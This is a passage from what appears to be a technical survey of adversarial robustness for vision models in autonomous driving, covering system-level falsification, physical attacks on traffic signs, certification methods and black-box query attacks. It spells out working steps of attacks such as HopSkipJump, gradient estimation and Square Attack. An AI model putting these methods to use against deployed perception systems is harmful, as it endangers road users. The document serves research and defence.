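5. **Check each error against the requirement.** The analyst runs the whole system with the real classifier. If the car violates the requirement, the search has found a system-level counterexample. If it does not, the analyst narrows the region and searches again until a failure turns up or time runs out.

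The first two steps take little computation because they need no pictures, and they rule out many cases. For example, a slow car far from the obstacle is safe either way because the radar leaves it time to stop, and a fast car that starts a few metres away will crash either way.

### What the braking experiments found

In the first experiment, the car started at up to 40 mph and up to 60 metres from a stationary vehicle. It only had to keep the distance above zero, a weaker requirement than the two-metre rule. Radar covered the last 30 metres, so the classifier mattered only between 30 and 60 metres. The paired values that Dreossi and colleagues report imply that the distance axis covers 200 metres. This range is 15% of that, so most of the errors that a search of the whole axis could find would be irrelevant to this test.

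The classifier AlexNet often missed vehicles in the middle of the road. When Dreossi and colleagues gave it a dark picture of one, with the car starting 40 metres away at 25 mph, the car crashed, with a robustness of −24.60. Other candidates were harmless. For instance, when the car started 50 metres away at 28 mph, it stopped with 9.93 metres to spare.

They also checked that the classifier's error was the cause. They kept the starting speed at 27 mph and the starting distance at 45 metres, but moved the vehicle sideways to a position where AlexNet was expected to recognise it. The robustness rose from −23.86 to 9.09.

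Inception-v3 misclassified fewer of the pictures. Seshia and colleagues show two of its errors. In one, the vehicle is too far away to be a hazard. In the other, the vehicle is slightly on the wrong side of the road and close enough that the error could cause a violation. The 2017 paper describes what seems to be this second picture and puts the vehicle 4.88 metres away. At that distance the braking system ignores the classifier, and the simulated car failed from exactly the same starting speeds as it did with perfect vision. The same error would be dangerous in a car that relied on its camera at close range.

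A second simulated car had no backup radar. Its brakes relied on a small network trained to detect cows, which had 95% accuracy on its validation pictures. Dreossi and colleagues varied the cow's position, its rotation and the amount of red in the picture, then ran some of the resulting errors through the simulator, where most led to a collision.

Jha conjectured in 2018 that an ordinary search for adversarial examples would mostly produce errors that leave the system safe. The first experiment fits this conjecture better than the second. The proportion of errors that make the system unsafe depends on what else the car can use to detect an obstacle, so no single figure will hold for all systems.

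### What the method can prove

A counterexample is a definite failure of the simulated system, because the last step runs the actual classifier and controller. A search that finds none is much weaker evidence that the system is safe. To prove that the requirement always holds, the analyst would have to prove each simplified system safe rather than simulate it, and cover the whole region of uncertainty rather than sample it. Dreossi and colleagues say nobody can expect such a proof for the systems they consider, which may have highly non-linear dynamics and parts whose workings are hidden.

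The subtraction in step 3 also relies on the assumption that a classifier can do no worse than be wrong every time. But a classifier that alternates between right and wrong answers might make the brakes engage and release repeatedly, causing a crash from a start that is safe both when the classifier is always right and when it is always wrong. That start would lie outside the region of uncertainty, so the search would never examine it.

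Random sampling can support a statistical claim instead of a proof. If 1,000 scenes drawn independently from a fixed distribution produce no violation, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate under that distribution is below about 0.3%. This bound is useful for estimating ordinary risk but of little use for estimating the risk from an attacker, who can choose the worst scene. Even for ordinary risk, *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025) lists basic questions that remain open, including when to stop testing and how to estimate the remaining risk.

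### Scenic and VerifAI

An analyst can list three settings by hand, but a busy junction may need dozens. In 2019 Dreossi, Seshia and others introduced Scenic, a Python-like programming language for describing a family of scenes. A Scenic program places the car under test and the objects around it, and gives each property a fixed value or a range. A pedestrian might wait between 7 and 15 seconds before crossing. Scenic then draws particular scenes at random. *David vs. Goliath* (2025) explains that Scenic can also choose properties the program leaves open, such as a car's model or colour.

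VerifAI, a toolkit from the same year, searches these scenes for failures. It picks a scene, runs a simulator, checks the trace against the requirement and can use the result to choose the next scene. Its search methods range from random sampling to global optimisation. VerifAI saves the failures in a table, which developers can check for patterns or use to retrain the model.

Researchers still use Scenic. *ScenicRules* (2026) uses it to build a benchmark for driving systems. *VAST* (2026) connects it to Autoware, an autonomous-driving program, and the AWSIM simulator, and describes it as the most suitable mature language for generating random scenarios. Language models have also begun to write Scenic programs. *David vs. Goliath* compares models of different sizes on this task, and *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) generates scenarios in an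 extended version of the language.

*ScenicProver* (2025) is a framework for verifying systems part by part, with probabilistic rather than certain results. *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (2026), which cites both VerifAI and the 2017 method, also works part by part and draws its conclusions from samples. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (2025) uses scenario programs as queries to search existing data.

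### Physical attacks on complete systems

A printed pattern that fools an object detector may not change what a car does. *Dynamic Deception* (2026), which puts adversarial patches on the T-shirts of simulated pedestrians, therefore tests its attack at two levels. The model-level test checks the detector's output, and the system-level test checks whether the car changes its motion and comes to a stop.

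Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested well-known attacks that hide stop signs at the system level. They printed the altered signs, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and measured how often four detectors found each sign at each distance. They fed these detection rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and control software. The most effective attack hid the sign from its detector 71.2% of the time, and the average across five attacks was about 45%. None of the attacks made the car run a stop sign in 10 runs at each of three speeds from 25 to 35 mph.

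Tracking software explains much of this result. It keeps track of an object between frames, so the car can respond to a sign that the detector detects only some of the time. If an attack hid the sign in 70% of frames, and frames were independent (real ones are not), the chance of hiding it in 20 frames in a row would be 0.7²⁰, or less than 0.1%. The attacks also tended to work at the wrong distances. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to brake. One attack with an overall success rate of 53.1% worked mainly beyond 20 metres, and the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

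Wang and colleagues then designed an attack called SysAdv that accounts for the car's braking distance and how large the sign looks from each distance. It raised the violation rate by about 70 percentage points. The earlier attacks had failed partly because nobody had designed them for a whole car, so their failure is weak evidence that the car is safe.

Tests on commercial cars gave a similar result. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three sign-hiding attacks on four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. They built the attacks on public detectors, without access to the cars' software. Of 30 combinations of attack, substitute detector, car and sign, 28 never worked. The other two, both using stop signs against the same car, each worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an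 average of 51.6% when the original papers transferred the attacks between academic models.

After seeing a sign for one second, three of the four cars kept it in memory for at least a minute, until they had driven past it. This makes signs harder to hide but easier to fake. If a car has five independent chances to detect a sign, and an attack has a 50% chance of succeeding at each, then an attack that hides a real sign must succeed all five times, which has a probability of 3%, while one that makes a false sign appear must succeed only once, which has a probability of 97%. Both attacks would succeed 50% of the time in a test on single frames, so component tests can understate the danger as well as overstate it.

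Wang and colleagues suggest that this memory is a major reason for the attacks' low success rate. Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the only car without it resisted every attack and the only car the attacks fooled had it. The cars also drove at 5 mph for safety, which gave them more time to detect the sign than at normal speed.

Other tests have found serious failures in whole systems. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial car in real driving conditions. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) found that OpenPilot, which steers and controls speed under a driver's supervision, was highly vulnerable to patches and often failed to detect the vehicle ahead at close range. Emergency braking with independent sensors was critical to preventing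 accidents, as radar was in the simulated braking system.

Results can also vary greatly between scenes. *Off the Rails* (2026) attacked four driving planners that learn to plan a route directly from sensor data. On one recorded drive, a patch designed to cause collisions did so with all four. Across all recordings, however, patch attacks had little effect on one planner, whose collision rate stayed at or below 3.7%. That planner did much worse under digital attacks, so its low collision rate is probably due more to the limits of a single printed patch than to the planner's robustness. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) takes the stop-sign result as a reason to test attacks on physical vehicles that respond to what they see.

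### Whether simulated failures happen on real roads

Most of the evidence on system failures comes from simulators, which may miss failures that happen in reality or report failures that do not. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls these errors false confidence and false alarms. It reviews 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving. Nearly all of them measured or validated something, but only 61 used more than one kind of measure, such as sensor accuracy together with safety outcomes. A simulator with more realistic images may still be wrong about whether a car is safe.

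*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compared verdicts directly, using Scenic, VerifAI and a real car on a test track. In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and then continues. The centres of the car and the pedestrian had to stay more than 2.5 metres apart. VerifAI ran 1,294 simulations, of which 2% broke this rule. Fremont and colleagues then repeated seven of the simulations on the track with a pedestrian dummy.

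| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (two cases) | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases (three cases) | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe (two cases) | 5 | 0 |

The simulator was therefore correct for 62.5% of the runs it predicted to be unsafe and 93.3% of those it predicted to be safe. The samples are small, and the eight runs in the first row repeat only two cases. Still, the results suggest that simulation is a good way to choose track tests, which take a lot of work. About eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day to do around 25 runs.

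Individual runs differed much more than the totals suggest. One case was safe in simulation, with a minimum distance of 5.85 metres, but the real car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy. Another case produced minimum distances from about 3 to 14 metres when repeated on the track. Fremont and colleagues also re-simulated four of the track runs using the recorded timings. At the worst point, the real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds. They concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

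The researchers also traced the likely cause of each of the six unsafe track runs. In one, the only run that ended in a collision, the car failed to detect the pedestrian. In four, the car planned poorly, switching between giving way and going ahead. In the other, it wrongly predicted where the pedestrian would walk. A search limited to image errors would have missed most of these failures.

Simulated pictures seem to be a bigger problem than simulated movement. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared four kinds of test using a small model car and indoor tracks: full simulation, a real car receiving simulated sensor data, a real car with virtual objects added to its real sensor data, and fully real driving. Differences in what the car sensed changed its behaviour more than differences in how it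 moved. Only the tests that added virtual objects to real sensor data reproduced the failures seen in real driving. A model car indoors differs greatly from a full-sized car on a road, but engineers in industry describe a similar problem. Those interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, said that a simulator good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception. They named lighting and shadows among the effects that are hard to reproduce, which is relevant to the braking search because brightness was one of its three axes.

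## Training and certifying models against semantic changes

A developer who can find a model's failures can also train the model on them. Adversarial training does this continuously, running an attack during training and updating the model on the result:

min over w of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ ∈ S(x) of L(w, x′, y) ]

Here w is the model's parameters, and S(x) is the set of inputs that an attacker can reach from x. The inner maximisation searches for the worst input in that set, and the outer minimisation adjusts the model to do better on it. Each adjustment may change which input is worst, so the inner search has to start again.

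The simplest version uses FGSM as the attack. Seshia and colleagues give its loss as L(w, x, y) + λ · L(w, x + δ, y), where δ is the FGSM change and λ weights the loss on the attacked copy. They also observe that more sophisticated attacks are harder to turn into a training loss. Virtual adversarial training, for example, looks for the small change that most alters the model's output probabilities, without needing the true label. Finding that change exactly is too hard, so the method uses an approximation that is accurate only for small changes.

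### Replacing the norm ball

For a semantic space, S(x) contains the inputs T(x; θ) for every permitted setting θ, and the inner problem becomes

max over θ ∈ Θ of L(w, T(x; θ), y)

Adversarial training uses almost the same formula for semantic changes as for pixel changes, but the search for the worst-case change is less reliable. Gradient search works well for pixels but, as Engstrom and colleagues found, often gets stuck on rotations and shifts. If the search misses the worst setting, the model trains on an easier example, and its training loss can fall without the model becoming robust. Trying several random settings and keeping the worst avoids using gradients in the search, but needs an extra run of the model for each setting.

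Rendering scenes makes the search slower still. In the vehicle-detection experiments in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), random sampling took 30 seconds on average to find one failure. Training consisted of 65 passes over 1,500 pictures, so finding a new failure for every picture in every pass would have taken about 34 days. The space was also too large to cover, because it had 14 settings and trying just five values of each would take more than six billion pictures.

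### Retraining on the failures that a search finds

Dreossi and colleagues collected failures in batches instead of searching at every training step. Their method, counterexample-guided data augmentation, works as follows:

1. A sampler picks a road background, one to three cars, their positions, and the picture's brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour.
2. An image generator draws the scene. It also supplies the correct boxes, because it placed the cars.
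3. The detector processes the picture. The picture counts as a failure if precision (the share of predicted boxes that are right) or recall (the share of cars found) is below 75%.
4. The failures go into the training set, and a table records their settings.
5. The developer retrains the detector and repeats the search.

The detector, SqueezeDet, started with 98.5% precision on ordinary generated pictures. Its precision ranged from 37% to 74% on sets of failures that different samplers collected. Adding 750 failures to the training set raised precision on these sets by 14 to 16 percentage points on average, depending on the sampler. Ordinary augmentation, which crops, flips and blurs existing training pictures, raised it by 4.9 points.

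Seshia and colleagues put the improvement at around 10%, which is close to the advantage over ordinary augmentation. That advantage is the fairer measure because the test pictures were ones the original detector had got wrong, so almost any retrained detector would get some of them right.

More varied failures improved recall more. Halton sampling, which spreads its points evenly, raised recall by 14.6 points, compared with 6.2 for a sampler that concentrated on regions where it had already found failures. Both raised precision by 16.1 points. *VERIFAI* (2019) builds the method into the VerifAI toolkit and lets the user choose between samplers that find varied failures and samplers that quickly find similar ones.

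The table of settings can also show what the failures have in common. In one set of 500, a recurring pattern was a white car facing away from the camera on a forest road. Dreossi and colleagues used such patterns to guide the search and found 329 failures in 10,000 tries, compared with 103 for random sampling. Retraining on 250 pictures found this way worked nearly as well as retraining on 750 found by other samplers.

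The search took longer each time the process was repeated, rising from about 6 hours in the first round to 14 in the second and 26 in the third. Dreossi and colleagues stopped the fourth search after more than 50 hours. They treat this growing difficulty as an informal sign that the detector was improving. Precision on ordinary pictures also rose, to 99.7% for the best detector of the third round. However, that detector's precision on the first round's failures was 83.8%, compared with 86.5% for its predecessor, so fixing new errors can bring back a few old ones. All the pictures were synthetic, and Dreossi and colleagues leave real photographs to future work.

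Retraining was less successful in the simulated braking system. A search of the whole system found cow positions, rotations and colours that led to collisions. Seshia and colleagues then added misclassified pictures to the cow detector's training set. They trained one network with the usual loss and another with a loss that takes confidence into account. Both reached about 92% accuracy on validation pictures, but with either network the car still hit the cow in an adversarial configuration, though more slowly than before, apparently because the networks detected the cow earlier.

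Earlier detection can reduce the damage even when it doesn't prevent the crash. A car travelling at 15 metres per second and braking at 7.5 metres per second squared needs 15 metres to stop. If it starts braking 8 metres from the cow, it hits the cow at about 10 metres per second. If it starts braking 12 metres away, it hits the cow at about 7 metres per second.

The two experiments used different networks and tasks, but together they show that retraining can reduce errors without making the system safe. The detector's improvement is an average over many pictures, while a single bad configuration can cause a crash. A developer cannot tell from an accuracy of 92% whether the remaining errors occur where the car needs to brake, and so has to search the whole system for failures again after retraining.

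### Whether robustness carries over between attacks

Training against pixel changes helps against some semantic attacks but not others. It gave substantial protection against Laidlaw and Feizi's recolouring attack, which moves colours only a little further than the pixel changes used in training, but almost none against Hosseini and Poovendran's much larger hue shifts. On rotated and shifted MNIST images, a network trained this way did worse than an ordinary one.

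Camera movement produces a similar pattern. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that networks from a verification competition keep their answers when the camera moves, and found that even PGD-trained networks can be highly vulnerable. For movements of up to 5 degrees, they could prove that the answer stayed the same for 61% of MNIST images when the camera rolled, which rotates the picture in its own plane, 25% when it turned sideways, and 5% when it tilted up or down. For CIFAR-10, the figures were 69%, 7% and 10%. These percentages may understate robustness, because a failed proof does not always mean that a real camera movement would fool the network.

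There is less evidence about the other direction. Semantic smoothing is a defence that generates new views of a radar image and takes a majority vote over the classifier's answers. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) reports that it improved robustness against every adversarial attack tested and also raised accuracy on clean images. Radar images differ greatly from photographs, so the results may not carry over. The accuracies are also measured rather than guaranteed, so a stronger attack could lower them.

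Perceptual adversarial training aims to protect a model against many kinds of change at once, including attacks not used in training. It keeps the min-max formula but limits the attacker by a learned distance, such as LPIPS, instead of a norm. The method inherits the weaknesses of the learned distance, which can stay small when the meaning of a picture changes.

An unforeseen-attack test evaluates a model on attacks left out of its training. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) reports that models trained against particular semantic changes were also more robust on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, two collections of corrupted photographs. These corruptions are fixed in advance, so they are an easier test than an attacker who searches for the most damaging one.

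For comparison, the best CIFAR-10 network that Bartoldson and colleagues reported in 2024 kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. That score measures resistance only to small pixel changes, and the results for rotation and camera movement show that it is not a general measure of robustness.

### Why one norm ball covers a rotation badly

Adversarial training provides no guarantee, since a better attack may find what the inner search missed. A certificate proves that the model's answer stays the same for every permitted setting:

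for every θ ∈ Θ, F(T(x; θ)) = F(x)

When T rotates an image, θ is a single angle, so the rotated images form a one-dimensional path through pixel space. This path curves, unlike the straight line produced by brightening. As the angle grows, an edge or stripe may pass over a given pixel, making its value rise and then fall. In an example from Durand and colleagues, a camera turns through 10 degrees while viewing a stop sign, and one pixel changes from black to white and then to grey.

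A norm certificate covers a semantic change only if its ball contains the whole path, and in L-infinity such a ball is often too large to be useful. A pixel that goes from black to white needs a budget of 1, which admits every possible image. Even a budget of 0.5 is too large. Every pixel value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of mid-grey, so the ball around any picture contains a plain grey square. No model can be certified at that budget on both a horse and a ship, because it would have to give the same grey square both labels. The slightly rotated pictures that Sharif and colleagues measured were at least 0.87 from their originals.

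### Bounding every pixel

One solution is to calculate how each pixel can change over a range of angles. Balunovic, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced DeepG, a tool that encloses each pixel's curve between two straight lines. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, explain the steps:

1. **Fit a line to samples.** DeepG calculates the pixel's value at several angles and fits a line below these points, as close to them as possible on average.
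2. **Limit the slope.** It calculates how fast the gap between the curve and the line can change as the angle changes. An upper limit on this rate is called a Lipschitz constant.
3. **Lower the line.** The curve may dip below the line between samples, so DeepG moves the line down far enough to rule this out. Suppose that the gap is 0.03 in the middle of a one-degree interval and can change by at most 0.1 per degree. Half a degree away, the gap could be as low as 0.03 − 0.05 = −0.02, so DeepG lowers the line by 0.02.
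4. **Check the network.** After finding an upper line in the same way, DeepG passes the bounds for all pixels through the network. The certificate holds if the lowest possible score of the correct class is higher than the highest possible score of every other class, which means that the margin cannot fall below zero.

The lines also admit some images that no rotation produces, because they do not fully capture how pixels change together. A network can therefore fail the check even if it classifies every rotated image correctly. Splitting the range of rotations into smaller pieces makes the lines fit more closely. For rotations of up to 30 degrees either way on MNIST, DeepG certified 86% of images with six-degree pieces and 98% with one-degree pieces. The network's ordinary accuracy, which is the upper limit for certification, was also 98%.

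Super-DeepG, Cohen and colleagues' successor to DeepG, makes precise certification faster by replacing DeepG's repeated searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for many pixels at once. It certified the same 98% of images in 0.4 seconds per image, compared with 211 for DeepG. For rotations of up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10, both tools certified 65% of images, but Super-DeepG took 7.6 seconds per image and DeepG took 2,390. Part of the speed-up comes from hardware, because DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. The percentages are based on only 100 images per dataset.

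The share of images a tool can certify also depends on how well the network suits the tool. On one CIFAR-10 network, Super-DeepG certified 65% of images, while FGV, a fast tool with looser bounds, certified at most 23%. On a network trained specifically for FGV, both tools certified about 63% of 10,000 images, and ordinary accuracy was 80.5%. TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and larger images, remains difficult. Super-DeepG certified 18% of its images for rotations of up to 5 degrees on a network without geometric training.

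Durand and colleagues extended the approach from flat rotations to camera movement. Their formulas apply to flat objects, such as road signs and runways, and account for perspective. They tested a classifier that tells pilots whether a runway is visible, which its developers had trained without robustness in mind. The method certified 16% of test images for camera shifts of 10 centimetres and 1% for turns of 1 degree. Larger movements are harder to certify because the pixel curves bend more. On MNIST, the share certified for sideways turns fell from 76% at 1 degree to 25% at 5 degrees and zero at 10.

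### Smoothing over the settings

Randomised smoothing avoids tracing bounds through the network. Li and colleagues' method, TSS, changes an input at random many times, runs the classifier on each version and returns the most common answer. For a brightness certificate, it draws random brightness shifts from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose that the classifier gives the leading class with probability at least p_A and any other class with probability at most p_B. No attacker can then change the winning answer with a brightness shift b that satisfies

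|b| < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. With σ = 0.2, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two positions are 1.28 and −1.28, so the certificate covers shifts of up to about 0.26.

The formula works because brightening a picture twice has the same effect as brightening it once by the total, as long as no pixel values are clipped. An attacker's shift therefore only moves the centre of the bell curve that the random shifts are drawn from. The old and new curves overlap, which limits how many votes can change.

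Rotation lacks this property, because each turn blends neighbouring pixels. Turning an image by 15 degrees twice therefore gives a slightly different result from turning it by 30 degrees once. TSS instead rotates the image to a series of closely spaced angles and uses random pixel noise to certify a small L2 ball of radius R around each result. It then calculates an upper limit, M, on the distance from any rotated image in the range to the nearest of these results. If M is less than R, the balls cover every rotation in the range and the certificate holds.

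Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model both classifies correctly and certifies. Li and colleagues measured it on 500 images from each dataset.

| Changes covered | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | 87.0% | 70.0% |
| Brightness and contrast, ±40% each | 82.4% | 61.4% |
| Scaling, ±30% | 58.8% | 26.4% |
| Rotation, ±30° | 63.6% | 30.4% |
| Rotation, ±30°, with brightness, ±20% | 61.4% | 26.8% |
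| The same, plus pixel changes of L2 size up to 0.05 | 55.2% | 26.6% |

In a comparison with TSS, DeepG certified 10.6% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 30 degrees. The gap was smaller for rotations of up to 10 degrees, where DeepG certified 62.5% and TSS certified 70.6%.

The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original classifier, so each prediction takes many runs. There is also a chance of up to 0.1% that sampling error makes a certificate wrong. On ImageNet, the benefit against actual attacks depended on the kind of change. Under the strongest brightness attacks tested, TSS kept 70.4% accuracy and an undefended network 18.4%, but under rotation attacks the figures were 37.8% and 37.0%. Under scaling attacks, the undefended network did better, with 49.8% compared with 36.4%. A stronger attack could lower the undefended network's score, whereas the certified accuracy of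 TSS is a lower bound on its accuracy under attack.

*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) applies smoothing to a learned search space. Its generator represents an image as ten on-or-off concepts, and the smoothing flips each one at random. At a 5% chance of flipping per concept, the vote over the random draws matched the reference label for nearly every image. At 30%, it matched for only 12.5% of images with one classifier and 9.0% with another. About 60% of the draws at 5% flip nothing, which partly explains the high agreement. At 30%, an average of three concepts flip, which may change what the picture shows, so the low agreement is not necessarily the classifiers' fault.

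### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers one starting image and one exact description of the change. A proof for rotations of up to 30 degrees does not cover 31 degrees, fog or a camera that tilts. The description includes small details, such as what fills the empty areas at the edges when a picture turns, and these affect how many images can be certified. For sideways camera turns of up to 2.5 degrees on CIFAR-10, Durand and colleagues certified 34% of images with black filling and 42% with a reflection of the picture. For rotation, TSS removes the need to choose a filling by blacking out everything outside a central circle, so its certificates apply to a system that does the same.

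Certifying a model against two semantic changes separately does not certify it against their combination. Suppose a classifier's margin is 1.0, and the permitted rotations and brightness changes can each reduce it by at most 0.6. Neither change alone can alter the label, but both together could bring the margin to −0.2. Laidlaw and Feizi saw this effect in practice when they combined recolouring with pixel changes.

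DeepG and TSS can certify combinations, but only those the analyst specifies. Each added setting enlarges the space the proof has to cover. Dividing a rotation range into 60 pieces takes 60 checks, and also dividing brightness and scaling into ten pieces each takes 6,000, because every combination needs its own check. Most of these methods also apply each change to the whole picture, while in a real scene one car may move forward as another turns. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) addresses this case by allowing several transformations to affect several objects in the same view.

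## What labels, scores and logits each give an attacker

The searches described so far differ mainly in which changes they allow. The model's output also matters, and its effect is easiest to see in experiments that vary only the output and keep the search space fixed. Most such experiments use pixel changes within a norm bound.

### One query at four levels of output

Consider a logistic model, which has two classes and needs only one logit, z:

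z = 2x₁ − x₂
p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here p is the probability of the class "positive". At the point (0.5, 0.2), z is 0.8 and p is about 0.6900, so the label is "positive". An attacker who doesn't know the weights wants to change the label to "negative" and begins by raising x₁ by 0.01.

| Output | Reply at (0.5, 0.2) | Reply at (0.51, 0.2) | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | positive | positive | Nothing about direction |
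| Score | 0.6900 | 0.6942 | The score rises by about 0.43 per unit of x₁ |
| Logit | 0.80 | 0.82 | The weight of x₁ is 2 |
| Gradient of the score | (0.43, −0.21) | not needed | Both slopes, from one query |

The attacker can tell from the score that raising x₁ was the wrong move. A third query, with x₂ raised instead, gives a slope of −0.21. The two slopes are in the same proportion as the weights, so three queries are enough to find the best direction.

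An attacker who sees only labels can find the same direction, but has to reach the decision boundary first. Lowering x₁ flips the label after a distance of 0.4, and raising x₂ flips it after 0.8, so x₁ has twice the effect. To locate each flip, the attacker starts with one point on each side of the boundary and repeatedly tests the midpoint, halving the gap each time. Narrowing gaps of 0.5 and 1.0 to less than 0.01 takes 6 and 7 queries. With the original point and the two far endpoints, that makes 16 queries instead of three. In a real network the boundary also curves, so the direction holds only near where the attacker measured it.

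### Labels: walking along the boundary

Because labels change only at the boundary, decision-based attacks start on the far side of it. The starting point is usually a heavily altered picture that the model already gets wrong or, for a targeted attack, a picture of the target class. The attacker then solves

minimise ‖x* − x‖ such that the model misclassifies x*

Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues introduced in 2017, does this with a random walk. At each step, it makes a small random move sideways and another towards the original picture, and keeps the result if the model still gets it wrong. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) reports that the attack needed more than 100,000 queries on ImageNet to find the smallest changes reliably. Later attacks cut this number by a factor of ten to a thousand.

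HopSkipJump, published by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright in 2019, chooses its direction with more care:

1. **Find the boundary.** The attacker runs a binary search between the misclassified picture and the original, which gives a point x_t on the boundary.
2. **Test the surroundings.** The attacker queries n pictures x_t + δuᵢ, where each uᵢ is a random direction and δ is a small distance. The reply φ is +1 if the model misclassifies the picture and −1 if it does not.
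3. **Average the replies.** The estimated direction is (1/n) Σᵢ φ(x_t + δuᵢ) uᵢ.
4. **Jump and repeat.** The attacker steps in that direction, further into the misclassified region, and searches for the boundary again from there.

In the logistic example, one boundary point is (0.1, 0.2). A small step from there that raises x₁ makes the label "positive", which is a failure, so the attacker uses the opposite direction, (−1, 0), in the average. A small step that raises x₂ makes the label "negative", so the attacker uses (0, 1). Their average points along (−1, 1), about 18 degrees from the best direction, (−2, 1), and more test points would bring it closer. At the original point, every nearby query would return the same label, so the average would depend only on which directions the attacker happened to draw.

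### Scores: estimating the gradient

An attacker with scores can replace the +1 or −1 with the measured change in the margin, and can do so anywhere, not just at the boundary. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, give a widely used estimator:

ĝ = (1/m) Σᵢ [ (f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x)) / μ ] uᵢ

Here f is the margin, μ is a small step, and each of the m directions uᵢ is drawn at random from a normal distribution. Ilyas and colleagues used an estimator of this type, natural evolution strategies (NES), in 2018.

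The logistic model shows why the estimate works, with p in place of f. Along the direction (1, 1), the score rises by 0.214 per unit, which contributes (0.214, 0.214). Along (1, −1), it rises by 0.642, which contributes (0.642, −0.642). The average is (0.428, −0.214), the exact gradient. Random directions rarely average to the exact gradient, so a real estimate contains noise, which shrinks as m grows.

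Finite differences take 301,056 queries to estimate one gradient for a 224 by 224 colour picture. NES takes m + 1, where the attacker chooses m, the number of random samples. The attacker can then take PGD steps, using the rough estimate in place of the true gradient. The same estimators also work on the latents inside a diffusion model.

Other attacks get more from each query by making assumptions about the gradient. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) describes two of them. Bandits assumes the gradient is similar from one step to the next and between neighbouring pixels. SignHunter estimates only whether each input value should go up or down.

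### Scores: random search

Random search skips the gradient altogether. The attacker proposes a change, queries the model and keeps the change only if the margin falls. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, built a very efficient attack on this rule. For an L-infinity budget of ε, it works as follows:

1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, moving each colour channel in each stripe up or down by ε at random.
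2. Pick a square at a random position. In a 224 by 224 picture the first squares are 50 pixels wide, or about 5% of the area, and later ones are smaller.
3. In each colour channel, set the whole square to ε above or ε below the original picture, again at random.
4. Query the model. Keep the square if the margin fell, and undo it otherwise.
5. Stop when the label changes.

Squares work well against many image networks because convolutional networks pass small square filters over the picture, and a filter responds most strongly when the change covers it completely. With 36 pixels to change, a 6 by 6 square covers 16 positions of a 3 by 3 filter, a 3 by 12 strip covers 10, and a 2 by 18 strip covers none. Andriushchenko and colleagues' attack needed 401 queries on average when it scattered the changed pixels at random and gave each its own sign, and 73 when it used squares with one sign per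 channel.

The table compares attacks on ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures, an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per picture.

| Attack | Failure rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 1.4% | 727 | 136 |
| SignHunter | 0.1% | 129 | 39 |
| Square Attack | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |

Scores explain only part of these results. On another network, VGG-16, the median for Square Attack was a single query, so the opening stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the pictures that the attack solved, before any score could guide the search. The budget of 0.05, about 13/255, is also well above the 8/255 usual for small photographs.

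### When the service returns only the top scores

An untargeted attacker needs only the two highest scores, which determine the margin, so a service that returns scores for the top two classes is as useful to them as one that returns all 1,000. A targeted attacker needs the score of the target class, which may be missing from a short list.

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks and found that few researchers had studied this middle level, where the attacker sees only the top scores. They adapted techniques designed for full scores and achieved the best results so far in this setting, but these attacks still did worse than the best label-only attacks. An attacker can always ignore the scores and run a label-only attack, so the result suggests that existing methods make poor use of partial scores.

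### Query counts under matched conditions

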